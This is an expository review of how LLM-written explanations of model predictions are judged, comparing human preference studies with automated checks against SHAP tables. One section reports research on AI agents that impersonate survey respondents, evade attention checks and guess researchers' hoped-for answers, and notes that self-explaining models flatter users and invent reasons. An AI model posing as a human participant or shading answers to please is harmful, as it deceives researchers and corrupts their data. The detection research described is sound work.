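# Judging language-model explanations of predictions by human preference studies or by automated metrics

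## What is being evaluated when a language model explains a prediction

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the predictions of complex models understandable to people. Banks, hospitals and researchers use many models that nobody can interpret directly, so XAI methods give a simpler account of why a model produced a particular output. That account has usually been a chart or a table of numbers. More recently, researchers have used large language models to turn the numbers into a few sentences of prose. Language models can also give reasons for their own answers.

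In a preference study, people judge explanations by rating them or choosing between them. In an automated evaluation, a program checks the text against data, or a second language model grades it or takes the place of a human participant. These methods can disagree, partly because "good" can refer to several properties of an explanation.

### A football prediction put into words

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest, a model that pools the outputs of many decision trees, to predict whether one of a team's players would win Man of the Match, the award for best performance in a game. They trained it on team statistics from the 2018 football World Cup, then used GPT-4 to explain individual predictions in prose.

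Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, reuse this dataset and give an example in which the forest puts a team's chance of the award at 55%, and so predicts that it will win. An XAI method called SHAP supplies a table of contributions, two rows of which read:

| Feature | SHAP value | This team | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | +0.134 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Attempts (shots) | −0.051 | 8 | 12.3 |

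The language model's narrative includes the 55%, gives the two goals as a main reason for it, and adds that the low number of attempts counted against the team. It also includes the statement that "scoring goals is a key factor in determining a team's performance", which is not in the table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such statements assumptions, and they elicit them by prompting the language model to suggest briefly why each feature might have mattered.

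*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes steps that recur across the field. A trained model makes a prediction, SHAP computes the contributions, a program ranks them by absolute size, and the top few go into a structured prompt along with some context. The process therefore leaves out the smaller contributions by design. The datasets that Martens and colleagues chose have roughly 25 to 40 features, while the prompt in the football example includes only the four largest contributions and an instruction to write about ten sentences.

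How much a language model should add to the numbers is a matter of taste as well as accuracy. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) write up one credit-scoring table in two ways. Their "description" lists each feature with its SHAP value, in order. Their "narrative" starts with the requested loan amount, which pushes towards a bad rating, and then presents the applicant's age and rental status as pushing the other way. They prefer the narrative because it tells the reader why the outcome occurred. But the connecting words add claims. A phrase such as "building on that shift" implies a sequence of reasoning that is not in the SHAP table.

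### Where the numbers come from

An attribution is a number saying how much one input feature raised or lowered a prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP as a way of computing attributions from Shapley values, a rule for sharing credit among players that comes from game theory. SHAP attributions obey an additive identity:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

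Here f(x) is the prediction, φ₀ is a base value (the output we would expect before knowing anything about the case), and each remaining φ is the contribution of one of the M features. For the football team, we can assume a base value of 0.50, a natural choice because the winner in every match comes from one of the two sides. Adding the contributions of goals and attempts gives 0.50 + 0.134 − 0.051 = 0.583. The prediction is 0.55, so the other features must together contribute −0.033.

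SHAP finds each feature's contribution by revealing the features one at a time and recording how the expected output changes. The order can matter, so SHAP averages over all orders. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, it outputs 1.5 if feature 2 is 1 and −0.5 if feature 2 is 0. The base value is the average output over the four possible inputs, 0.75. The prediction to explain is the output of 1 when both features are 1.

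| Order of revealing | Feature 1 moves the output | Feature 2 moves the output |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, then feature 2 | 0.75 to 1 (+0.25) | 1 to 1 (0) |
| Feature 2, then feature 1 | 1.25 to 1 (−0.25) | 0.75 to 1.25 (+0.50) |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0 | +0.25 |

The identity holds, since 0.75 + 0 + 0.25 = 1. With more features the average becomes

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

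where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive attribution satisfies three conditions at once: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so as to rely on it more.

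In the tiny model, feature 1 alone guarantees the output in this case, and changing feature 2 would do nothing, yet SHAP gives feature 1 a score of zero and feature 2 all the credit. Létoffé and colleagues call such scores misleading and argue that researchers should reassess conclusions drawn from SHAP. The scores can be defended on the grounds that SHAP is meant to report average changes in an expectation, not to find the feature that guarantees an output, and feature 1's two changes cancel. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue roughly this when they say that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers. That seems a fair defence of the score, but it is a weaker defence of a narrative based on it, because readers will take "feature 1 played no part" literally.

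Even within SHAP, the numbers depend on what it means for a feature to be unknown, and readers rarely see which definition was chosen. When attempts are "unknown" for the football team, the method can fill in shot counts from any team, or only from teams that also scored twice. Sarpong and Commey note that the two choices are guaranteed to give the same values only if the features are statistically independent, which goals and shots are not. The numbers differ even more between attribution methods. The same survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An attribution is also not a causal effect, so the −0.051 does not mean that the team would have had a better chance of the award if it had shot more.

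### When a model explains its own answer

Suppose instead that someone asks a chatbot whether the team will win the award and why, and it answers yes, because of the two goals. This answer may read exactly like the narrative about the forest, but it isn't based on a table. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call such texts self-explanations and give reasons to doubt them. The model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, without separate access to its own computation. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. And models tend to flatter the user or invent things, which produces coherent reasons for wrong outputs.

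Testing a self-explanation means experimenting on the model. A common method is to delete the part of the input that the explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues think this method is unreliable for language models because a model's answers vary from run to run and can change when a comma is removed. A model may also ignore the input and answer from its training data. For example, a chatbot trained on text about the 2018 World Cup might still name the right team after the goals are deleted from the prompt.

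Still, self-explanations carry information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other language models predict a model's behavior with and without its self-explanations. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models propose edits to a text that would change their own decision. Larger models' edits succeeded more often. Prompting the models with a rationale made the edits look more like human reasoning but succeed less often.

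The texts that Martens and colleagues call "LLMstories" are an intermediate case. The language model sees the forest's input and prediction but no SHAP values, so it has to guess the reasons. An evaluator can still compute the SHAP table afterwards and compare the text with it. When a chatbot explains itself, the evaluator usually has no such table to compare with.

### Four meanings of a good explanation

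*Faithfulness to the attributions* means that a narrative reports the attribution table correctly. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measure it by extracting the claims from the narrative and comparing them with the table. They add that a narrative that matches the table is also faithful to the forest if the table itself is fully faithful.

*Faithfulness to the model* is whether an explanation describes what actually produced the prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats it as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and so must deviate from it somewhere.

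*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explicitly defines it as independent of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful. Plausibility also depends on the reader, because a doctor may reject a medical explanation that convinces a patient.

*Usefulness* is how much an explanation improves what its reader can do, such as predicting the model's output on a new case or noticing when it is wrong. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from the quality of the text. It tested a narrative-writing method that had scored well on coherence and plausibility, and found that the narratives did not raise readers' accuracy on any of five tasks, though language models stood in for the human readers.

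Each property can occur alone. The four invented texts below all explain the football prediction, under slightly different circumstances.

| Text | Circumstances | What holds | Why the rest fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Scoring two goals hurt the team's chances, and taking few shots helped." | A software fault reversed the signs in the table before the language model received it. | Faithfulness to the attributions | The forest treats the goals as a plus. Fans find the text absurd, and anyone who trusted it would predict the forest badly. |
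| "Fouls settled this one." | Fouls guarantee the forest's output here, but SHAP gives them 0, as in the two-feature model. | Faithfulness to the model | The text contradicts the table. Few fans would believe it, and with no number or direction it helps nobody predict the next match. |
| "Wave after wave of shots made this team's star impossible to overlook." | Table and forest are as in the original example. | Plausibility | The team shot less than average, and the table counts this against it. The reader learns something false about the forest. |
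| "The colour of the shirts decided it." | A faulty language model writes nonsense like this only when the forest's prediction is wrong. | Usefulness | Shirt colour is in neither the table nor the forest, and nobody believes the text. Readers who therefore distrust the prediction are right to. |

The shirt-colour text adapts a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, in which a system highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with the highlighting, although it reveals nothing about how the model works. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions are compatible if an explanation can help users without being safe to rely on. A reader who relies on the shirt-colour signal benefits only while nonsensical explanations happen to coincide with wrong predictions,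 and cannot tell when they stop coinciding.

The reversed-signs text has a counterpart in a real experiment. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues deliberately flipped the signs of the attributions in their tables, but the narratives still gave the original sign for 15% to 31% of the features, depending on the language model. The models apparently wrote what was plausible instead of what the table showed. Those narratives were less faithful to the attributions the models received but happened to be more faithful to the forest.

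Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness to the model, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

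*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by how close they come to actual use. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. It gives the strongest evidence and requires the most resources. *Human-grounded* evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simplified task. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change to get a different output (counterfactual simulation). *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure as a proxy for quality.

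*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) reports that research on narratives mostly relies on automatic checks, user surveys and language-model judges. Asking people which narrative they prefer is human-grounded evaluation, and it becomes application-grounded only if those people are doing the real task, such as loan officers deciding real applications. Checking a narrative against its SHAP table is functionally grounded. So is using an LLM judge, a language model that scores explanations against written criteria, even when the criteria concern qualities that people would otherwise rate. Using a simulated participant, a language model that does the task in a human's place, is also functionally grounded, although the task itself comes from human-grounded evaluation.

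Three of these four approaches therefore involve no people. For evaluation without people, Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure it relies on. They also allow proxies where a method is still immature or where an experiment on people would be unethical.

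## The case for asking people, and what it costs

Researchers usually judge the other three approaches against human studies. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) calls human evaluation the usual "gold standard" for generated text and notes that researchers now also use it to check LLM judges.

### Why ask readers

An explanation works only if somebody understands it. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare explaining to sending a signal, where the sender cannot know that it worked until someone confirms receiving and understanding it. They object to papers that assume an explanation is clear because it is short or written in natural language, since a short text in the reader's own language can still be confusing. Experts who help design an explanation method cannot confirm that its explanations are clear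 either, because they can be badly overconfident about how well they understand them.

Readers also want different things from an explanation. A rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change, while the loan officer wants to know whether to overrule the model. Checking a narrative against its SHAP table gives the same result for both. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) points out that automated measures are not guaranteed to reflect what people prefer.

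Readers can also object to problems that no automated metric has been built to detect. When Martens and colleagues invited comments from data scientists, five of them complained that the narratives made assumptions that might be wrong. One described a narrative as "postulating beyond the facts". The next year, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues included such assumptions among the things they measured automatically.

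### What the different designs can show

The simplest design asks people to rate an explanation, for example by agreeing or disagreeing with "I understand this decision algorithm" on a five-point scale. Ratings measure readers' impressions of an explanation, so they suit plausibility and satisfaction. They are weaker evidence of understanding because, as Rong and colleagues note, people's perceived understanding often differs from their actual understanding. Ratings are also hard to interpret without a comparison. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations raise satisfaction whether or not they are correct, so a study that compares a new explanation with no explanation will nearly always favour the new one.

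In a paired choice, people see two explanations of the same prediction and pick the better one. This avoids the problem that two people who think equally well of an explanation may rate it differently, one giving it a 4 and the other a 5. But one explanation wins even when both are bad, and the result depends on what an explanation is compared with. Suh and colleagues found studies that compared a new method with a baseline that had grammatical errors or logical flaws.

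Task studies measure what people can do with an explanation. Forward and counterfactual simulation are two such tasks, and Rong and colleagues list several more. With the football forest, participants might say whether another goal would raise the predicted chance of the award, which of three teams the forest will score highest, or whether the forest has got a particular match wrong. The researcher then compares people who had the explanation with people who did not, because any football fan can guess that goals help. The difference between the groups shows how useful the explanation is for that task, which neither ratings nor choices measure. Researchers can also check for harm. If readers accept more of the forest's wrong predictions when they have a narrative, the narrative has made them trust the forest too much.

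Tasks need questions with known answers and take participants longer. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends designing a task in which good performance indicates that the explanation gave helpful information. But if a model is too complicated for anyone to follow in their head, people will fail to predict its outputs even with a good explanation, so their performance won't show whether the explanation was good.

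Researchers must also decide whether each person sees one version of an explanation or several. Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 user studies of explanations and found that about 55% used a *between-subjects* design, in which each person sees only one version. Nothing carries over from one version to another, but differences between people add noise, so these studies need more participants. One had 1,250 people for five versions. About 30% used a *within-subjects* design, in which everyone sees every version, so each person's responses can be compared with each other. This design is useful when experts are scarce, and one study used only 14 medical professionals and another only five radiologists. However, someone who has just read a good narrative about the forest will bring that knowledge to the SHAP chart that follows, so researchers usually vary the order. The remaining 15% or so mixed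 the two designs, for instance by giving explanations to only one group and then showing that group several kinds.

### The "Tell Me a Story!" surveys

Martens and colleagues ran four surveys on explanations written by GPT-4. They recruited respondents for the image survey and the general-audience survey through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The data scientists they surveyed were unpaid and came from the researchers' own network, but not from their research group.

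| Survey | Respondents kept | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 82 of 160 | Six images that a classifier had mislabelled | Wrote a two-line reason for each error, then compared it with GPT-4's |
| General audience | 66 of 70 | Two predictions, each with its features and a narrative | Said whether the narrative was a convincing interpretation |
| Data scientists | 36 of 49 | The same, plus the SHAP values and plot | Answered the same question, and said whether the narrative added value to the plot |
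| Comprehension | 68 of 75 | Eight credit decisions, four with a narrative and four with a SHAP plot | Answered questions in the role of a bank employee |

The image survey used counterfactual explanations, which identify a part of the image that changes the classification when blurred. For a lighthouse that the classifier mistook for a missile, that part was a cloud, and GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a launch. Respondents found GPT-4's reason at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases, and in 66.8% when GPT-4 guessed without the counterfactual. The researchers tested both figures against 50%, a low baseline because ties counted in GPT-4's favour. If the options were worse, similar and better, random answers would have given 67%.

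The general audience found the narratives convincing in 123 of 132 judgements (93.2%). In the same survey, 92.4% agreed that the narratives were easy to interpret, 87.5% felt they reached an understanding faster, and 79.7% felt more confident in their understanding. Those who answered no mostly complained that the narratives covered too few features, a result of instructing GPT-4 to use only the most important ones.

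Data scientists were less impressed, though they found the narratives convincing in 77.8% of cases and a valuable addition to the SHAP plot in 81.4%. Only 38.9% said the narratives made them more confident in their own understanding, and 44.4% said they understood faster. When they imagined a general audience, these figures rose to 91.7% and 88.9%. Six respondents saw little added value because the narratives mostly repeated the plot. One said it was easier to check a narrative against the numbers than to write one from scratch.

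These scores are high, but the general audience answered the yes-or-no question without seeing a dull list of the same features or a deliberately wrong narrative for comparison. We therefore can't tell from the 93.2% how much of the approval depended on the narrative being good. The comprehension survey is better evidence because it included a comparison and three of its questions had correct answers.

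| Question | Correct with narrative | Correct with SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would a change in two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the credit? (agreement with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The 50-point gap is probably partly due to the wording, because the researchers had told GPT-4 to end each narrative with a summary. Readers of a narrative could match one summary to another, while readers of a plot had to work out the answer themselves. The 16-point gap on the effect of changing two features is a better guide to what readers learned about the model. Each question also concerned a different applicant, so an easier case could explain part of any gap.

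The same respondents show why researchers should measure behaviour as well as opinion. When asked which format was faster, 72.1% chose the narratives. But on average they took 10.6% longer with the narratives, although the difference was not significant.

None of the surveys tested whether the narratives were faithful to the attributions. The general audience never saw the SHAP values, so they could not have noticed if a narrative reversed a sign. The data scientists had the values but were asked whether the narrative was convincing. The comprehension survey came closest, since a narrative with the wrong main reasons would have led readers to wrong answers, but it covered only four narratives. Some narratives did contain errors. In one example printed in the paper, a rejected loan applicant is described as living in "their own house", but the table beside it lists the applicant's housing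 as rented.

### Money, experts and delay

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what human ratings cost. The researchers had a language model grade explanations, and recruited 48 people through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants, to rate some of the same explanations for comparison. Each person received £6.50 for 20 to 30 minutes. In that time they rated six explanations of one prediction about a telephone company's customer on eight qualities, for a total of 48 ratings per person.

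- 48 people × £6.50 = £312
- 48 people × 48 ratings = 2,304 ratings
- £312 ÷ 2,304 = about 13.5p per rating

The language model produced 138,016 ratings in the same project. Collecting one human rating for each of these would cost about £18,700 at that rate. But people disagree, so one rating per item would be weak evidence. Using 48 raters for every item, as in the human study, would cost about £897,000. All these figures are minimums, because Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* lists a platform fee and, where it applies, VAT on top of the participant's reward.

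Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, spent $8.44 to generate 2,197 narratives and grade them with a language model. That is 0.38 US cents to write each narrative and score it on all four of their metrics. One human rating of one quality costs dozens of times as much.

Still, a well-chosen sample of the 138,016 items would be enough for most purposes, and £312 is little next to a researcher's salary. The cost matters more when a team has to repeat the study. Zytek and colleagues compared 13 ways of prompting the narrative-writing model on nine datasets, and a human study would have had to cover each combination they wanted to judge. A team may also have to repeat the study when new language models come out. Martens and colleagues thought the narratives from Gemini and Llama were less convincing than GPT-4's, but they call this anecdotal, and they surveyed people only about GPT-4's.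 They expected later models to do better, which a new survey would have to confirm.

Some participants are hard to recruit even for good pay. Rong and colleagues cite a review of 73 sources on expertise in which most studies had only five to ten experts. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study. Twenty-one of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer users, and only six of those 21 recognised the small sample as a limitation. Many researchers recruit students instead, but Suh and colleagues doubt that students can stand in for the pilots, doctors or security analysts the explanations are meant for.

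Human studies also have to discard some responses. Martens and colleagues sent the image survey to 160 people and kept 82, after removing those who left the questionnaire incomplete, failed attention checks or misunderstood the task. Some had typed random words to get paid.

Human studies also require administrative work. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues obtained clearance from a university ethics commission, informed participants about the study, obtained their consent, let them withdraw before submitting, and stored the answers in protected files. These steps are reasonable protections for participants, but they take time, and a team that changes its prompt every day cannot repeat them for each version.

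User studies can also be hard to reproduce across datasets and tasks, which Cedro and Martens give as a reason to prefer automatic metrics for systematic comparisons. Poor reporting makes this worse. Of the 128 explainability papers with human studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not give the number of participants. But human judgements of explanations can sometimes be reproduced. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated part of an earlier study in which people ranked three explanations of fact-checking verdicts by how much they covered. They used 40 inputs, and their results supported the original conclusions despite slight differences. The original authors helped by supplying instructions and raw results.

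### How many answers a study needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether readers prefer a new prompt's narratives to the old one's. If readers have no preference, the new version should win half of the paired choices. The number of choices needed depends on how far the true preference, p, lies from 50%:

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a preference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real one. For a true preference of 55%, the top of the fraction is about 1.40 and the bottom is 0.05, so n is about 780. For 60%, the bottom doubles to 0.10 and n falls to about 195. Halving the distance from 50% that a study can detect therefore roughly quadruples its size.

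Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues paid people £15.60 an hour. At that rate, a person who takes two minutes to read two narratives and choose one costs 52p, so 780 people cost about £406 before fees. Testing 12 new prompts against an existing one this way would take 9,360 choices and cost about £4,900.

These numbers assume independent choices, but one person's choices are usually correlated, since someone who likes short texts will keep choosing them. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If each person makes ten choices and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the team needs about 1,480 choices instead of 780. Only about 150 people are needed to make them, so asking each person several times is still usually worthwhile. The choices should also cover many predictions, because even a thousand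 people comparing two narratives about the same football match would only establish a preference about that match.

Many published studies are far too small by this standard. A study with 68 people making one choice each, the same number who answered the comprehension survey, would reliably detect a preference only if about two thirds of readers shared it. With 16 people, roughly 85% would have to share it. Small studies can find large effects, such as the 50-point gap in that survey, but they cannot reliably show which of two competent prompts is better. According to *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), Peters and colleagues examined 220 user studies of explanations and found that most neither justified their sample size nor limited their conclusions to the people sampled.

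### How rarely researchers ask

Most papers on explainability report no human study. Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to search a large database of publications and preprints, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms in the title or abstract that suggested human testing. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method with people.

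That figure is probably too low, because the search excluded workshop papers and would have missed any paper that mentioned its user study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues say that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would include human tests. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of about 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated with users. The two counts cover different sets of papers, so the true share depends on what counts as an explainability paper, but in both a large majority had no human test. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review in which 97% of papers said that explanations serve users, although most had not run a user study, so the lack of testing is not because researchers have other audiences in mind.

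### Language models among the respondents

The case for human studies depends on people giving the answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in online surveys. The agent has an assigned age, income and education, remembers its earlier answers, and types at a human pace with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and supply answers that confirmed it. Preference studies are particularly vulnerable to such answers because it is often easy to guess which explanation is the researchers' own.

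Westwood showed that such fraud is possible, but not how common it is. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for it on seven platforms. They used tests that distinguish software from people, such as checking typing patterns and including instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed at least one test, compared with 2.4% of people the researchers had met in person. On Mechanical Turk, 41% failed. The researchers built one agent that always escaped detection, but it needed full knowledge of the tests and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

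A study by Prolific staff and outside academics also found that Mechanical Turk was the worst platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the researchers flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine its detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the threat and treats separate risks as one. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

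A separate risk is that real participants ask a chatbot for help. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found signs of it in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though people can do that for innocent reasons. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of the 155 researchers surveyed had noticed language-model use in their own data.

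The most direct evidence is more reassuring. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched 712,930 Prolific study submissions to the ChatGPT histories of the 408 workers who made them, all regular ChatGPT users. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of these submissions. Although 68% of the workers had done so at least once, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The method cannot detect help from other chatbots, which most of these workers also used. But chat histories record what people did, whereas copying and pasting is only a sign of possible help, so this study deserves more weight for Prolific as a whole. The rate could still be much higher in a study with many tedious writing questions.

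The effect of contamination depends on how the AI respondents choose. Suppose human readers are evenly split between two narratives, and every AI respondent picks the one the researchers favour. With 1% AI respondents, the favoured narrative gets 50.5% of the choices, which is harmless. With 6% it gets 53%, and with 41% it gets 70.5%, which would look like a strong preference. If the AI respondents chose at random instead, a 41% share of them would shrink a 60% preference among human readers to about 56%, and the study would need nearly three times as many choices to detect it.

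On this evidence, preference studies on Prolific still mostly survey people, but those on Mechanical Turk may not. There is no evidence that chatbots answered the 2023 surveys by Martens and colleagues, but other teams may be unable to repeat them on the same platform. Zhang and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk announced it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

Existing safeguards are also poorly suited to preference studies. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, but Prolific's detector for chatbot help screens only free text. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 decided cases in which the instructions had banned AI. Asking participants to type a reason for their choice, as Martens and colleagues did when someone found a narrative unconvincing,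 at least gives the researcher some text and typing to check. This precaution matters most when the human answers will be used to validate an LLM judge, because if a language model produced some of those answers, part of the measured agreement would be between two models.

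## The case for checking explanations against data automatically

Whether a narrative matches its attribution table does not depend on anyone's opinion. If SHAP gives the football team's low number of shots a contribution of −0.051, a sentence saying that it helped the team is false, even if every reader likes it. Supporters of automatic checking argue that researchers should check for such errors by comparing the text with the data, because readers who can see neither the table nor the model have little basis for judging.

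Readers may even prefer explanations that contain errors. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* trained a random forest on German loan applications from the 1970s. According to SHAP, three facts that sound damaging counted in the applicants' favour: having no checking account, having no or unknown savings, and having a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o-mini never described these facts correctly. An applicant will see nothing odd in reading that a lack of savings hurt the application, but the true statement that it helped looks like a mistake.

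### Why approval cannot measure faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg made the general argument in 2020. It concerns faithfulness to the model, and it has four steps:

1. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction.
2. Judging whether it does so requires knowing what that reasoning was.
3. People who read explanations do not know this. If they did, they would not need the explanation.
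4. Their judgement must therefore rest on how convincing the explanation is, which is plausibility.

They conclude that human judgements of quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. For similar reasons, they think people cannot supply faithful explanations for a program to learn from. They also warn against using human-provided correct answers in these evaluations, because an explanation method should work for a model's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones. Suppose the forest wrongly predicts the award because it gives fouls too much weight. A faithful explanation would cite the fouls, but an evaluator who compared it with a football expert's reasons would mark it down.

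The third step of the argument applies only to unaided judgement, because people with access to data can check one claim about a model without understanding the whole model. Someone who reads that two goals raised the team's chances can change the goals to zero and look at the new prediction. A data scientist can compare a narrative with the SHAP table line by line.

Jacovi and Goldberg's later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, supports a better objection. It calls the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" because people read human-like behaviour into an explanation that may not match the causes of the model's decision. For example, the statement that few shots lowered the team's chances agrees with the table, but some readers will take it to mean that the team should have shot more, which a SHAP value does not establish. Comparing the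 narrative with the table can't reveal that misreading, so people are needed to find out what a narrative conveys, although their approval can't settle whether what it conveys is true.

### Turning the narrative back into a table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated the line-by-line comparison in December 2024. They took 60 predictions, 20 each from datasets about football, credit and students' results. Four language models wrote a narrative for every prediction, and members of the research team wrote one too. Their check has three stages.

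1. A second language model, GPT-4o, receives the narrative and a list of the forest's features, but not the SHAP values.
2. For each feature in the narrative, it records the rank (how important the narrative makes the feature), the sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction), the value (such as two goals) and any assumption about why the feature mattered. It leaves the value or assumption empty if the narrative has none.
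3. Simple code compares the ranks, signs and values with the original table. The assumptions need other measures, because the table does not contain them.

GPT-4o does not grade the narrative here, as an LLM judge would. It only fills in a form, which for the football narrative begins like this:

| Feature | Rank | Sign | Value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 0 (most important) | +1 | 2 | Scoring is key to a team's performance |
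| Attempts | 1 | −1 | 8 | More shots suggest a more dominant team |

The code calculates agreement separately for ranks, signs and values:

agreement = Σ δ(xⱼ, xⱼ*) / (n − n₀)

Here xⱼ is the extracted entry for feature j, and xⱼ* is the true entry. δ is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. n is the number of features in the narrative, and n₀ is the number of empty entries.

Suppose the other two features in the football table are fouls and corners, and the narrative presents fouls as more important than attempts.

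| | Goals | Attempts | Fouls | Corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in the table | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank in the narrative | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Match (δ) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rank agreement is 2/4 = 0.5. If all four directions are right, sign agreement is 1. If the narrative gives correct numbers for goals and attempts and no numbers for the other two, value agreement is 2/(4 − 2) = 1.

Rank agreement is a harsh measure, since a single swap halved the score. If the narrative had moved corners from last place to first and kept the rest in order, every rank would be wrong and the score would be zero. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest Kendall's tau as a possible replacement. It is the number of feature pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The swap leaves five of the six pairs in the right order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

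Value agreement does not penalize a narrative for leaving out numbers, and its formula does not count omitted features. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* therefore separately measures the share of the most important features that each narrative mentions. This share averaged between 94% and 100% for the five models it tested.

### How well the extraction works

The check's accuracy depends on the model that fills in the form. To test whether the check misses errors, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the features before the narratives were written, which produced 60 narratives with wrong ranks or signs. The check flagged all 60. They then ran it on the 60 human-written narratives, and it flagged eight. Seven of these turned out to contain real mistakes or wording too ambiguous to give a rank or sign, so the check wrongly flagged one of the 53 correct narratives.

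These are good results from a small test. A method that missed 5% of faulty narratives would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 60. Shuffling a table also tends to create several errors at once, and the check needed to find only one, so a narrative with a single subtle error would be a harder test. The seven flawed human narratives show that even researchers who knew what the task required made mistakes.

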